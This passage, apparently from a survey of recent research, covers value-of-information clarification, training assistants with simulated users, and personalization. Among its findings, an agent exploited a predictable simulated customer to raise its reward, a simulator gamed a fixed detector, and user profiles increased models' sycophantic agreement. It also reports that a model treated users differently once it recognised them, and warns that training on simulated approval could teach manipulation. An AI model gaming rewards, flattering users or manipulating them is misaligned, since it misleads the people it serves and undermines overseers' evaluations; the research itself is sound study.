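Decision theory has had a way to calculate this since the 1960s, called the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$, it is

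$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\,\max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a)],$$

where $U(a)$ is how well action $a$ serves the user. The first term is the expected result of acting after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected result of acting now. The assistant should ask if the difference is greater than the cost of the question.

For example, a user asks, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means the original. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Asking "Which version?" subtracts 0.1 from the score. If the user can correct a wrong answer, doing so subtracts 0.2.

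| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Edmund Gwenn", with no chance of correction | 0.7 × 1 | 0.70 |
| Ask which version, then answer | 1 − 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Say "Edmund Gwenn" and let the user correct it | 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) | 0.94 |

If the user can't correct a wrong guess, asking is better than guessing, because the question has a value of 0.3, well above the burden it puts on the user. If the user can make corrections, guessing is better, because the user would have to answer a question every time but make a correction only 30% of the time. Asking becomes better again once the burden of a correction exceeds a third of the value of a right answer, which could easily happen when the assistant is about to send an email or delete a file.

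Whether the assistant should ask a question depends on the stakes as well as its uncertainty. In one of Dong and colleagues' experiments, a correct guess of an animal is worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10, while the penalty for asking a question is the same in both. If the penalty is 0.05 and the assistant is already 97% sure, asking can add at most 0.03 for the animal but up to 0.3 for the diagnosis, so a question can be worthwhile only for the diagnosis. An assistant that always stopped asking at a fixed level of confidence would treat the two cases alike.

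Uncertainty alone is also a poor guide to what to ask. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant doesn't know what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table is probably more useful.

To use the formula, an assistant has to forecast the user's answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that does this by simulation. In the paper's question-answering tests, the model lists five things the user might mean, gives each a weight, and writes five candidate questions. It then simulates how a user with each intention would answer each question, for 25 answers in total. After each simulated answer, it updates the weights, writes the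 reply it would then give, and estimates how good that reply would be. It asks the best question only if asking scores higher than replying now.

They also tested REVOIR in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

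The gains on ambiguous factual questions were smaller. With Llama 3.1 8B, immediate answers scored 0.49 out of 1 for correctness and REVOIR scored between 0.54 and 0.55. The same model scored 0.62 when it saw the correct answer and only had to put it in its own words. As in the film example, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct it. At its most generous setting, questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation, with 1.3 corrections, and correctness stayed about the same.

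Sometimes the best choice is to cover every meaning of a question instead of guessing one or asking the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question by listing four versions with their actors. It habitually covered every meaning this way, and its immediate answers scored higher than those of the methods that could ask questions. The scoring favored this approach because it didn't penalize length, but a user would probably rather read two names than answer a question first.

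The calculation depends on how good the model's probabilities are. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence was a less reliable guide to their accuracy in medical diagnosis than in guessing animals. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.96 using the value-of-information method, because it asked questions whose benefit was smaller than the penalty. It would have scored 0 by never asking.

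### When a satisfied reply means little

Zeng and colleagues tested CToM only with simulated users, and they call a study with real people the most important next step. Results with real users could be very different in mathematics, where the simulated user has the reference answer and is instructed to object to wrong solutions. Its replies therefore indicate whether a draft is correct, and an assistant that learns to predict them partly learns to predict its own mistakes. The rules that detect dissatisfaction flagged 95.6% of the simulated user's replies to wrong answers and 19.6% of its replies to right ones.

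A student who needs help with a problem usually can't check the solution. If the assistant sends a convincing wrong answer, an accurate prediction of the student's reply might be "Thanks, that makes sense!", and the loop would stop there. Predicting this user more accurately would make the loop worse at catching errors. Real users also tend not to voice their complaints, as the ThoughtTrace notes showed.

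*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) shows that people often accept faulty answers even when they have all the information they need. In its experiment, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Each person had a list of requirements, such as installation within a week, and received three recommendations from an assistant, two of which broke one requirement. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves.

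The people who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss that a recommendation violated a requirement if the assistant had asked about that requirement. The recommendations they received also followed the preferences they had just given, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer.

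A predicted "looks great" is therefore a safe reason to stop revising only when the user would notice a failure and object. For other failures, the assistant needs a check that doesn't depend on the user's reaction, such as running the code's tests or comparing the installation date with the one-week limit. It can use the predicted reply for matters the user can judge, such as tone and length.

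## Training assistants with simulated users

CToM and CollabLLM learned from simulated users because reinforcement learning takes far more conversations than developers could pay people to have. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained customer-service assistants for 1,000 steps, with 64 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, or about half a million conversations. Logs of old conversations are a poor substitute because they only record how people responded to the replies they actually got, while an assistant in training keeps producing new replies and needs a user who can react to them. Simulation also avoids exposing real people to a half-trained assistant.

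An assistant trained with simulated users adapts to the way those users behave. If they are unusually patient and clear, it may never learn to cope with people who aren't.

### Prompted users and trained users

The most common simulator is an ordinary assistant prompted to play a user with a given goal. This requires no human data, and the model can follow detailed instructions about the task, but it still writes like an assistant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves airline and shop customers. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customers in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.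 Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once and to complain less when something went wrong.

That makes the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks for people and up to 77.8% for simulated customers. Phan and colleagues report a larger gap for a GPT-5.5 agent, with 63.6% for people and 82.4% to 84.4% for users simulated by three prompted frontier models. The human figure is identical even though the agent is different, so they may have taken it from the earlier experiment. If so, some of the gap would come from the better agent.

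UserLM-8b, a simulator that Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages in 2025, writes less like an assistant. Its opening messages were about as varied as real users'. On a measure of how rarely the messages share words, UserLM-8b scored 94.6%, real users 94.0% and GPT-4o 74.4%. When UserLM-8b played the user in coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

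Naous and colleagues explain this drop by the simulated users being more realistic, but a simulator can also make a task harder by describing it badly. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent did worse with all four specialized simulators than with people. They attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complex instructions. On their 100-point index of similarity to real users, UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2. The best simulator scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

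In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) count a simulated conversation as valid if the simulated user conveys at least 80% of the task's requirements, ends the conversation properly, avoids basic errors such as slipping into the assistant's role, and passes as human with at least one of three detectors.

| User | Requirements conveyed (%) | Passes as human (%) | Valid conversations (%) |
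|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| SFTUser-14B | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real people | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

UserLM-2.0, their own model, starts with the same kind of training on real messages, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards both completeness and naturalness. It still does poorly on complicated requests. Its share of valid conversations falls from 91% when a task has one requirement to 13% when it has seven, while the share for real people falls from 88% to 82%.

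Another successor, *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains a simulator to imitate particular people. A judge model sees someone's past messages and two possible next ones, one real and one simulated, and the simulator earns a reward when the judge takes its message for the real one. Wang and colleagues then gave 360 people the same kind of choice. For chats with assistants, people picked the simulated message 57% of the time (±5 points). A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so a higher rate means the simulated messages fit people's idea of a human message better than real ones do. In early experiments the judge had also come to favor simulated messages over real ones, so Wang and colleagues gave no extra reward for scores above 5 on its 7-point scale.

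### Which simulator produces a better assistant

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* measures how useful a simulator is for training, whereas all the tests above measure how closely a simulator resembles people. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. After each conversation of up to five turns, two judge models scored the assistant from 0 to 10, and the average was its reward.

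Every simulator used the same underlying model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first was given only a role-playing prompt. The second took its opening message from a real conversation in WildChat and generated the remaining user messages. The third received a random persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers. The fourth was SFTUser-14B from the table above, fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat.

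The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist of about 11 things that a good answer should do:

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the original assistant (%) | Checklist items satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1 |
| Plain role-play | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 59.9 | 56.6 |
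| Role-play with personas | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4 | 61.5 |

The persona version did best among the role-players, but it won only 51.0% of direct comparisons with the version that used real opening messages, a margin that could easily be chance. One real opening message per conversation seems to help about as much as a set of invented personalities.

Next, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. In each of at least five turns, they saw answers from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there. The assistant trained with plain role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the original, so people noticed no improvement. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the role-play version. With at least 450 choices per pair, both results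 are clearly above chance.

Participants often described the winning assistant as personal and attentive to context, although it lost when they wanted something brief. They found the role-play version thorough but stiff, and said it overused bullet points. Suh and colleagues suggest that it did worse because a role-playing model reacts predictably, so an assistant trained with it sees only a narrow range of conversations and is unprepared for others.

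The advantage probably doesn't extend to every kind of task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more checklist items than the role-play version in creative writing, and 10.2 more in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Training with a better simulated user evidently makes an assistant better at accommodating people but not at solving problems. Since the human study covered only writing, where the difference is largest, its 58% figure may be too high for everyday use.

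### Bigger simulators and unfamiliar ones

Suh and colleagues found that enlarging the simulated user improved the resulting assistant when the simulator was fine-tuned on human messages, but made no significant difference when it was prompted with a persona. When they replaced the model behind the persona prompts with newer ones, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the resulting assistants won 60.0% and 63.3% of comparisons with the original, against 61.3% before. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters led to win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came with the largest. A likely reason is that a more capable role-player writes more fluently but not more like a real user, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the same human messages.

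The researchers also paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't met in training. One of these, SFTUser2, had learned from later WildChat conversations, with other assistants. The judges' scores, converted to a 100-point scale, show how much of each improvement carried over:

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
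|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| SFTUser2 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The role-play assistant gained 20.0 points with the simulator it was trained with but only 11.9 with SFTUser2, which was new to it. The other assistant gained 20.2 and 21.7 with the same two simulators, although SFTUser2 is closely related to the one used in its training. In tests with a fine-tuned simulator, the second assistant's lead over a role-play version also grew as conversations went on.

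Suh and colleagues propose this kind of test as a cheap substitute for a human study. It ranks the assistants correctly, but it would have overstated the improvement. People couldn't tell the original assistant from one that gained 11.9 points with a simulator it hadn't been trained with. One reason may be that the judge models were the same as in training, so the assistant could have learned what those models score highly as well as how to deal with users.

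That gap matters for other results, because few projects test their trained assistants with people. Phan and colleagues trained one agent with prompted GPT-5.5 as the user and another with their own simulator, MIMESIS. They had trained MIMESIS on human conversations and ThoughtTrace notes, and also to show 13 awkward habits, such as raising its requirements little by little or not cooperating with clarifying questions. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine unfamiliar simulators, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. This is good evidence that it learned something more general, but its advantage with real users could be larger or smaller.

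### When the assistant learns the simulator's habits

An assistant can also get worse with other users while it improves with the simulated user it trains with. For *LOGIGEN*, Zeng and colleagues trained two agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The only difference between the two training setups was the simulator's temperature, which was 0.1 for a predictable customer and 1.0 for a more varied one.

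The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. The researchers then tested both agents throughout training with a different simulated customer, GPT-4.1. On retail tasks, the first agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply, even though its training reward stayed high. There was no such fall with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. With GPT-4.1, the score of the agent trained at temperature 1.0 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first agent's.

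The reward came from a program that compared the shop's database with the state it should have been in after the conversation, not from the customer's opinion, so the first agent really was completing more tasks when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. Zeng and colleagues think the agent had found ways of phrasing questions that drew extra hints or convenient answers from that model. Such phrasing works almost every time on a customer who always responds the same way, but less reliably on one whose responses vary. Because GPT-4.1 is not a person, the curves don't show what would have happened with real customers, but people differ from DeepSeek-V3.2 at least as much as GPT-4.1 does.

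The same thing can happen when the simulator is the model being trained. Gul and colleagues first rewarded their simulator for fooling a fixed detector of simulated text. Within 75 steps, it reached the maximum reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The finished simulator passed as human in only 11.3% of conversations, compared with 42.0% without any reward for naturalness. To prevent this, they retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, which raised the rate to 71.8%.

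The simplest way to make an overly predictable simulated user more varied is to raise the temperature, and Zeng and colleagues also suggest mixing several models and personas. But more varied users aren't necessarily more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a persona prompt to correct the differences they had found, some of the simulated user's habits became more like people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

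Even a simulator that starts out realistic may become less so as the assistant changes during training. SFTUser learned from logs of people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the assistant's replies may stop resembling anything in those logs. The simulator then has to extrapolate, and the assistant can learn to exploit its errors. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and running it for only a turn or two. This leaves less time for errors to build up, but it also hides the benefits of questions that help only later in the conversation. The alternative is to collect new human conversations during training, which brings back some of the cost that simulation was supposed to avoid.

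### Why the highest score is too high

Part of the problem would remain even if the simulator had no habits to exploit. Suppose an assistant writes 16 drafts that are all equally good, with quality $q$, and a simulated user scores each of them. Draft $i$ gets the score $q + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each score is right on average. But the assistant sends the draft with the highest score, and that is the one with the luckiest error:

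$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\,(q + \varepsilon_i)\Big] = q + \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 16\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{15}\,dx \approx q + 1.77\,\sigma.$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. Any of the 16 drafts can score highest, and the other 15 must then have smaller errors. The top score therefore overstates quality by about 1.8 standard deviations. If every draft deserves 3.5 out of 5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the chosen draft will score about 4.4.

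The overstatement grows with the number of drafts:

| Drafts | Average overstatement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

In this example, a longer search raises the top score without improving the chosen draft. If the drafts do differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score still helps on average, but part of that draft's lead is due to luck, and that part also grows as the search continues.

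Averaging several simulated reactions to each draft reduces independent errors. With 25 reactions, $\sigma$ falls to a fifth of its value. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that the simulator makes every time, and with such an error, searching through more drafts can lower the true quality of the chosen reply. Suppose that one draft in 100 is bad but contains something that always makes the simulator rate it above any good draft. Among 16 drafts, the chance of at least one such draft is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%. Among 300, it is 95%, so the assistant will nearly always send a bad reply.

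Reinforcement learning is a very long search of this kind. It also makes highly scored replies more frequent, so a trick that starts in one reply out of 100 may end up in most of them. This fits the *LOGIGEN* curves, where improvements from the early steps carried over to another customer but those from later steps mostly didn't.

### A simulator that rates the assistant

In their 2026 work on latent feedback, Naous and colleagues used the simulator's own 1-to-5 rating of each reply as the reward. The rating is part of a private assessment that also includes a thought, a verdict on whether the assistant followed the instructions, a label for the reaction (criticism, praise or neither), and a few words of feedback. In one simulated conversation, the user wants to build a browser extension and the assistant misunderstands the set-up. The simulated user explains the misunderstanding in the private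 thought and gives a rating of 2, but writes only "try something different" in the next message.

The simulator learned to write these assessments from about 229,000 examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the examples from the WildChat logs because the real users never rated anything. On conversations held out from training, the three trained simulators' ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.39, 0.43 and 0.45, with higher correlations for larger simulators. These figures measure agreement with Gemini's estimates of user satisfaction, which may be wrong.

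Naous and colleagues compared their models with real users on 909 conversations in which people got help with mathematics or documents and then rated the assistant. The correlations with these ratings were 0.38 to 0.40, and larger models did no better. Prompted models of the same sizes had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34.

The private thoughts don't explain this advantage. A version of the middle-sized simulator that produced only a rating and then a message correlated slightly better with Gemini's ratings than the full version did (0.45 against 0.43), and it also matched real users' complaints better. The full assessment did make the messages more realistic.

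Naous and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as an assistant with different combinations of simulator and reward, and tested it on WildBench:

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Checklist items satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 28.8 |
| Prompted | Separate judge model | 39.8 |
| Prompted | Simulator's rating | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuned on messages only | Separate judge model | 40.6 |
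| Fine-tuned with assessments | Separate judge model | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuned with assessments | Simulator's rating | 41.4 |

The clearest benefit is that training without a separate judge took less than half as much computation and worked about as well. The choice of simulator mattered far less, since plain prompting already produced 11.0 of the 12.7 points gained, and the trained assistants differed by hardly more than the variation between test runs. The best simulator had learned to imitate Gemini's ratings, and Gemini also judged the checklists, which might have favoured that simulator slightly. Nobody has tested these assistants with people, and in Suh and colleagues' study a small gain on WildBench disappeared in tests with people.

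A simulator with a correlation of 0.4 is a weak guide for choosing replies. If both sets of ratings follow normal distributions, it ranks two randomly chosen conversations correctly about 64% of the time, versus 50% by guessing. Under the same assumption, the top-rated of 16 drafts would on average be about 0.7 standard deviations better than a typical draft, compared with 1.77 if the ratings were perfect.

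Even that may be too optimistic, because the correlations compare ratings across many different conversations, some of which went badly for obvious reasons. Training, as in CToM, instead compares several attempts at the same task, which may differ only slightly. A simulator could be good at recognizing a failed conversation but poor at choosing between two decent replies, just as a digital twin can predict which questions people agree on without distinguishing one person from another.

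Random errors mainly slow training down, because they largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, but consistent errors add up. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's length. If a simulator is equally generous to every reply, this does no harm, since training only compares attempts with each other. But if it is more generous to replies that are long, confident or flattering, the assistant will learn to write them. Naous and colleagues also designed their simulator to ignore mistakes that a user couldn't notice, so its rating doesn't teach the assistant to avoid them. In the worst case, an assistant trained on simulated approval can learn to manipulate its users.

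Developers can watch for this during training by regularly testing the assistant with other simulators and judges. They can stop training when those scores level off while the reward keeps rising. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the assistants rank the same. Only the test with people would have shown that Suh and colleagues' role-play assistant, which gained 20 points in simulation, was no better than the original.

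## Assistants that adapt to one user over time

Training with simulated users gives an assistant habits that it brings to every conversation. It can also adapt to one person without further training if the software adds a user model to the text the assistant reads before answering.

### Where the user model comes from

Part of a user model comes directly from the user, who might type "keep answers short" into a settings page. Another part comes from memory. After a conversation, a model summarizes what the user revealed, and the software includes that summary in later conversations.

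Assistants also infer traits that the user hasn't stated. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, apparently because it has inferred that the user is French.

Users can correct a setting or a stored summary if the software shows it, but an inference is harder to contest because it may not be written down anywhere. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 borderline requests along with an email address and a short memory file that identified the user. The model was suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than it was with ordinary users when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more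 often when the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticizing AI. These figures are rough because each identity had only about 100 requests. Across the main experiments, the model's written reasoning mentioned recognizing the user in fewer than 1% of trials.

### Reading and changing inferred traits

Researchers can look for a model's inferences about its user in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a trait from a weighted sum of these numbers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict the user's age, gender, education and social class, and showed the predictions on a dashboard beside the chat. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), mentioning a transistor radio could change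 the predicted age to "older adult".

Users could also change a guess, and the software then pushed the model's activations toward the new value, a technique called steering. This changed the model's answers, sometimes including the facts it stated. For example, what it said about flights to Hawaii depended on the user's inferred income.

The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that this is weak evidence of an internal user model. A classifier that saw only the words and letter sequences of the same conversations was 92% to 98% accurate. Language models had written those conversations while playing users with assigned traits, so the wording revealed the traits. The changed answers are better evidence because they show that the steered activations affect what the model does.

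Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained one system both to read a model's guesses and to change them. They first had the model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, and they treated its answer probabilities as its beliefs. A second copy of the model saw the questions but not the conversation. With $h$ for the first copy's activations and $g$ for the second's, the system computes

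$$v = A h, \qquad g' = g + B v,$$

where $v$ is a summary of the user in 128 numbers and $g'$ is what the second copy then works with. Training adjusts only the matrices $A$ and $B$, until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. Since that copy never sees the conversation, everything it knows about this user has to pass through $v$.

To change a belief, the researchers moved the activations from the typical $v$ for one value of a trait toward the typical $v$ for another. In Llama 3.1 8B, this flipped 78% of the answers about that trait. Steering the raw activations by the same amount flipped 21%, and a random push flipped 13%. The method isn't very precise, because it also flipped 37% of the answers about other traits. In the other two models, it beat steering the raw activations by 13 and 23 percentage points.

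Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on messages with explicit clues about the user worked almost perfectly on similar messages, with F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99, but scored only 0.39 to 0.43 on what the models inferred from natural conversations. An experiment that uses messages stating the user's traits may therefore reveal little about what a model infers from ordinary chat.

The inferences are often wrong. Choi and colleagues used synthetic prompts to train a decoder, a model that reads these inferences from another model's activations. On real conversations, the decoder's answers matched the gender implied by Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour 73% of the time, but the user's actual gender only 61% of the time. A model with little information about a user may fall back on a default. In Holmov and colleagues' data, the probes classified the average user as a middle-income European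 man, though without much confidence.

The traits a model infers about its user affect what it recommends. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in cues such as slang or a mention of Kwanzaa, then asked five models to recommend films. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white users changed none. Recommendations tended to change more when the model's activations differed more between the two conversations, with correlations of up to 0.87.

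In the three models where it was tried, removing this signal from the activations worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that occasionally increased stereotyping. But removing one trait's influence without disturbing another's worked only for some models and traits.

### Five days of personalized advice

To find out how personalization affects people over time, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day they asked for advice on an assigned topic about relationships, such as setting boundaries. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

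- The control chatbot kept nothing between sessions.
- The memory chatbot received a growing summary of the person's earlier sessions.
- The survey chatbot received a description of the person based on a questionnaire about their personality, life events and hobbies, which all participants had filled in.

The table compares the two personalized chatbots with the control. The differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

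| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the chatbot personalized its replies | +0.67 | +0.79 |
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.17 | +0.10 |
| Regret about sharing information or about decisions | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| Finding the chatbot creepy | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Finding its replies appropriate | −0.07 | −0.08 |
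| Willingness to follow its advice, first session | −0.35 | −0.41 |

Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but most of the expected harms didn't appear. They felt no closer to the personalized chatbots, felt no more regret, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a separate task about new uses for a household item. The expected benefits didn't appear either. Closeness and ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose over the five days, but about equally in all three groups.

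The memory group did accept more plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance. The group also shared an average of 3.34 personal details per session, compared with 3.04 in the control group. That difference just missed statistical significance, though the number also grew faster from day to day in the memory group. They didn't describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed that they were sharing more.

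It is harder to explain why people were less willing to follow the personalized chatbots' advice at the start. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built any rapport. They also mention that the instructions on how to personalize, which both chatbots had, could be the cause. This second explanation fits the memory chatbot's result better, because that chatbot had no memories in the first session. The survey group's willingness later caught up with the control group's.

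At the end of the study, the survey group was also more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group, by 0.29 standard deviations. Comfort with asking other people had fallen in the control and memory groups.

The researchers planned the study to detect differences of 0.30 or more, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. It also tested only facts that participants supplied, because the chatbots had instructions not to speculate about anything else. The results therefore don't cover the guesses about income or gender that probes detect.

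### Personalization and sycophancy

Akbulut and colleagues measured how people reacted to the advice but not whether it was good. An assistant that knows a user's opinions can also agree with them more easily. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,298 messages, each written for one of 953 fictional people and designed to draw a sycophantic reply. They labelled the claims in advance and counted agreement as sycophancy only when the claim called for correction or qualification. Their automated grader agreed with human labels about 92% of the time.

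Fourteen models answered each message, first on its own and then with different material in front of it:

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long science and mathematics conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
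| Long science and mathematics conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time without any added material, and a one-paragraph profile of the user increased that rate by roughly a third. All 14 models got worse, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which rules out the extra text as the cause.

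Real profiles would often do less harm than this, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit the person in the profile, whereas an actual user's profile may have nothing to do with the question. A profile that fits the message may also make a doubtful claim look better supported. The user's tone had a larger effect than the profile. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, but only 14.0% of those that signalled a lot.

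An earlier experiment, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), collected real histories from 38 students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and made an average of 90 queries each. Models then answered requests for personal advice with and without each student's history, and another model judged whether the answers were too agreeable. Adding a memory profile increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

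For Llama 4 Scout, the profile had no significant effect, but the full conversation history increased agreement by 25%. A synthetic conversation that didn't come from the user increased it by 15%. Much of the effect may therefore not have depended on information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' science conversations had the opposite effect, perhaps because they were impersonal.

Jain and colleagues also asked participants how closely explanations of political topics reflected their views. Giving the model a participant's history brought the explanations closer to that participant's views only when the model could infer those views correctly. A more accurate user model can therefore make this kind of sycophancy worse. The near-zero results for GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that an assistant can use a profile without becoming much more agreeable.

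### One question from two users

An invented example shows what a profile should and shouldn't change. Farah and Greg both ask, "Can I take ibuprofen for my sore knee?" Farah is a healthy pharmacist who uses a screen reader. Greg has kidney disease, has asked for plain language, and often says that doctors exaggerate the risks of painkillers.

| What the assistant knows | Change to the answer | Result |
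|---|---|---|
| Farah uses a screen reader | Gives doses in sentences instead of a table | Easier to use |
| Farah is a pharmacist | Uses technical terms | Quicker to read |
| Greg wants plain language | Explains the risk in everyday words | Easier to understand |
| Greg has kidney disease | Tells him to avoid ibuprofen unless his doctor approves | Safer for him |
| Greg thinks doctors exaggerate | Softens the warning | Misleading |

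The first three changes affect only the answer's form, such as its length, vocabulary or examples. They are usually low-risk because Farah will notice a wrong format and can ask for another. But a change of form can also remove substance, for instance if the assistant shortens Greg's answer by leaving out the warning.

The last two changes affect the verdict. Greg's kidney disease makes ibuprofen more dangerous for him, so he should get a different answer from Farah, but his opinion of doctors doesn't change the danger. A useful test from Choi and colleagues is whether a fully informed user would endorse the adaptation. Greg would presumably approve of the plain language and the kidney warning, but not of a warning softened to suit his opinions. The dashboard's flights also fail this test, because someone on a low income may want the cheapest option first but still needs to know which flights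 exist.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers could summarize profiles differently or leave them out when a task calls for factual correction. Leaving out Greg's whole profile would also omit the fact that he has kidney disease, so filtering out only his opinions would be better for him.

His case is also a good argument for memory. Without it, he would have to mention his condition every time he asked about medicine, and the answer could be dangerous if he forgot once. Farah would have to explain in every conversation that she can't easily use tables. For someone who finds typing difficult, that repetition could make an assistant too tiring to use. People also seem to like some kinds of personalization. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which users preferred models fine-tuned on their own preferences to ordinary models and to models given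 information about the user in the prompt.

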